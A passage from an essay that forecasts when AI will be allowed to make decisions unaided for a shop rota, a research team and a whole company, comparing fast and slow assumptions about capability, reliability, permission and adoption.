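The shop gets zero years for capability because Luna already arranged shifts, though it kept track of them badly, and zero years for permission because current laws mostly don't regulate scheduling. A research team gets a longer reliability period because projects take months to succeed or fail. The company gets ten years for permission on the assumption that investors, courts and insurers will want a long track record before they accept an AI's decisions at that level.

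Other people would choose very different numbers. The next table uses one set of assumptions for someone who largely agrees with Lifland and colleagues and another for someone who largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. Neither group has endorsed these assumptions.

| Job | Fast assumptions (*C*, *R*, *P*, *A*) | Date | Slow assumptions (*C*, *R*, *P*, *A*) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop rota | 0, 0.5, 0, 1 | Mid-2028 | 1, 2, 1, 5 | End of 2034 |
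| Research team | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | End of 2028 | 5, 5, 3, 5 | End of 2041 |
| Whole company | 1, 1, 3, 2 | End of 2031 | 10, 10, 25, 15 | End of 2066 |

The two sets of forecasts differ by six and a half years for the rota and 35 years for the company, so people who disagree sharply about AI could still expect it to write rotas within the same decade.

Better models would also bring some dates forward more than others. In the first table, if AI became capable of leading a research team two years sooner, the date would move from the end of 2032 to the end of 2030. The same improvement would not change the company's date, which depends on permission. For the rota, two of the three years are for adoption, so persuading buyers could bring the date forward more than improving the model.

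The formula may underestimate the company's wait. If lawmakers and insurers wait for evidence of reliability before they start to consider permission, the periods add up instead of overlapping, and the wait becomes 3 + 5 + 10 + 5 = 23 years, which moves the date to the end of 2049.

The forecast could also be too slow, because it only counts AI that decides without approval. Executives don't need anyone's permission to sign whatever the AI proposes, so *P* drops out and the company's wait falls to 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 years. If they also trust the AI as soon as it seems capable, without collecting the evidence first, *R* drops out too and the wait falls to eight years. On these assumptions, AI would have real authority over one in ten suitable companies by the end of 2034, seven years before it had the formal authority to run them.
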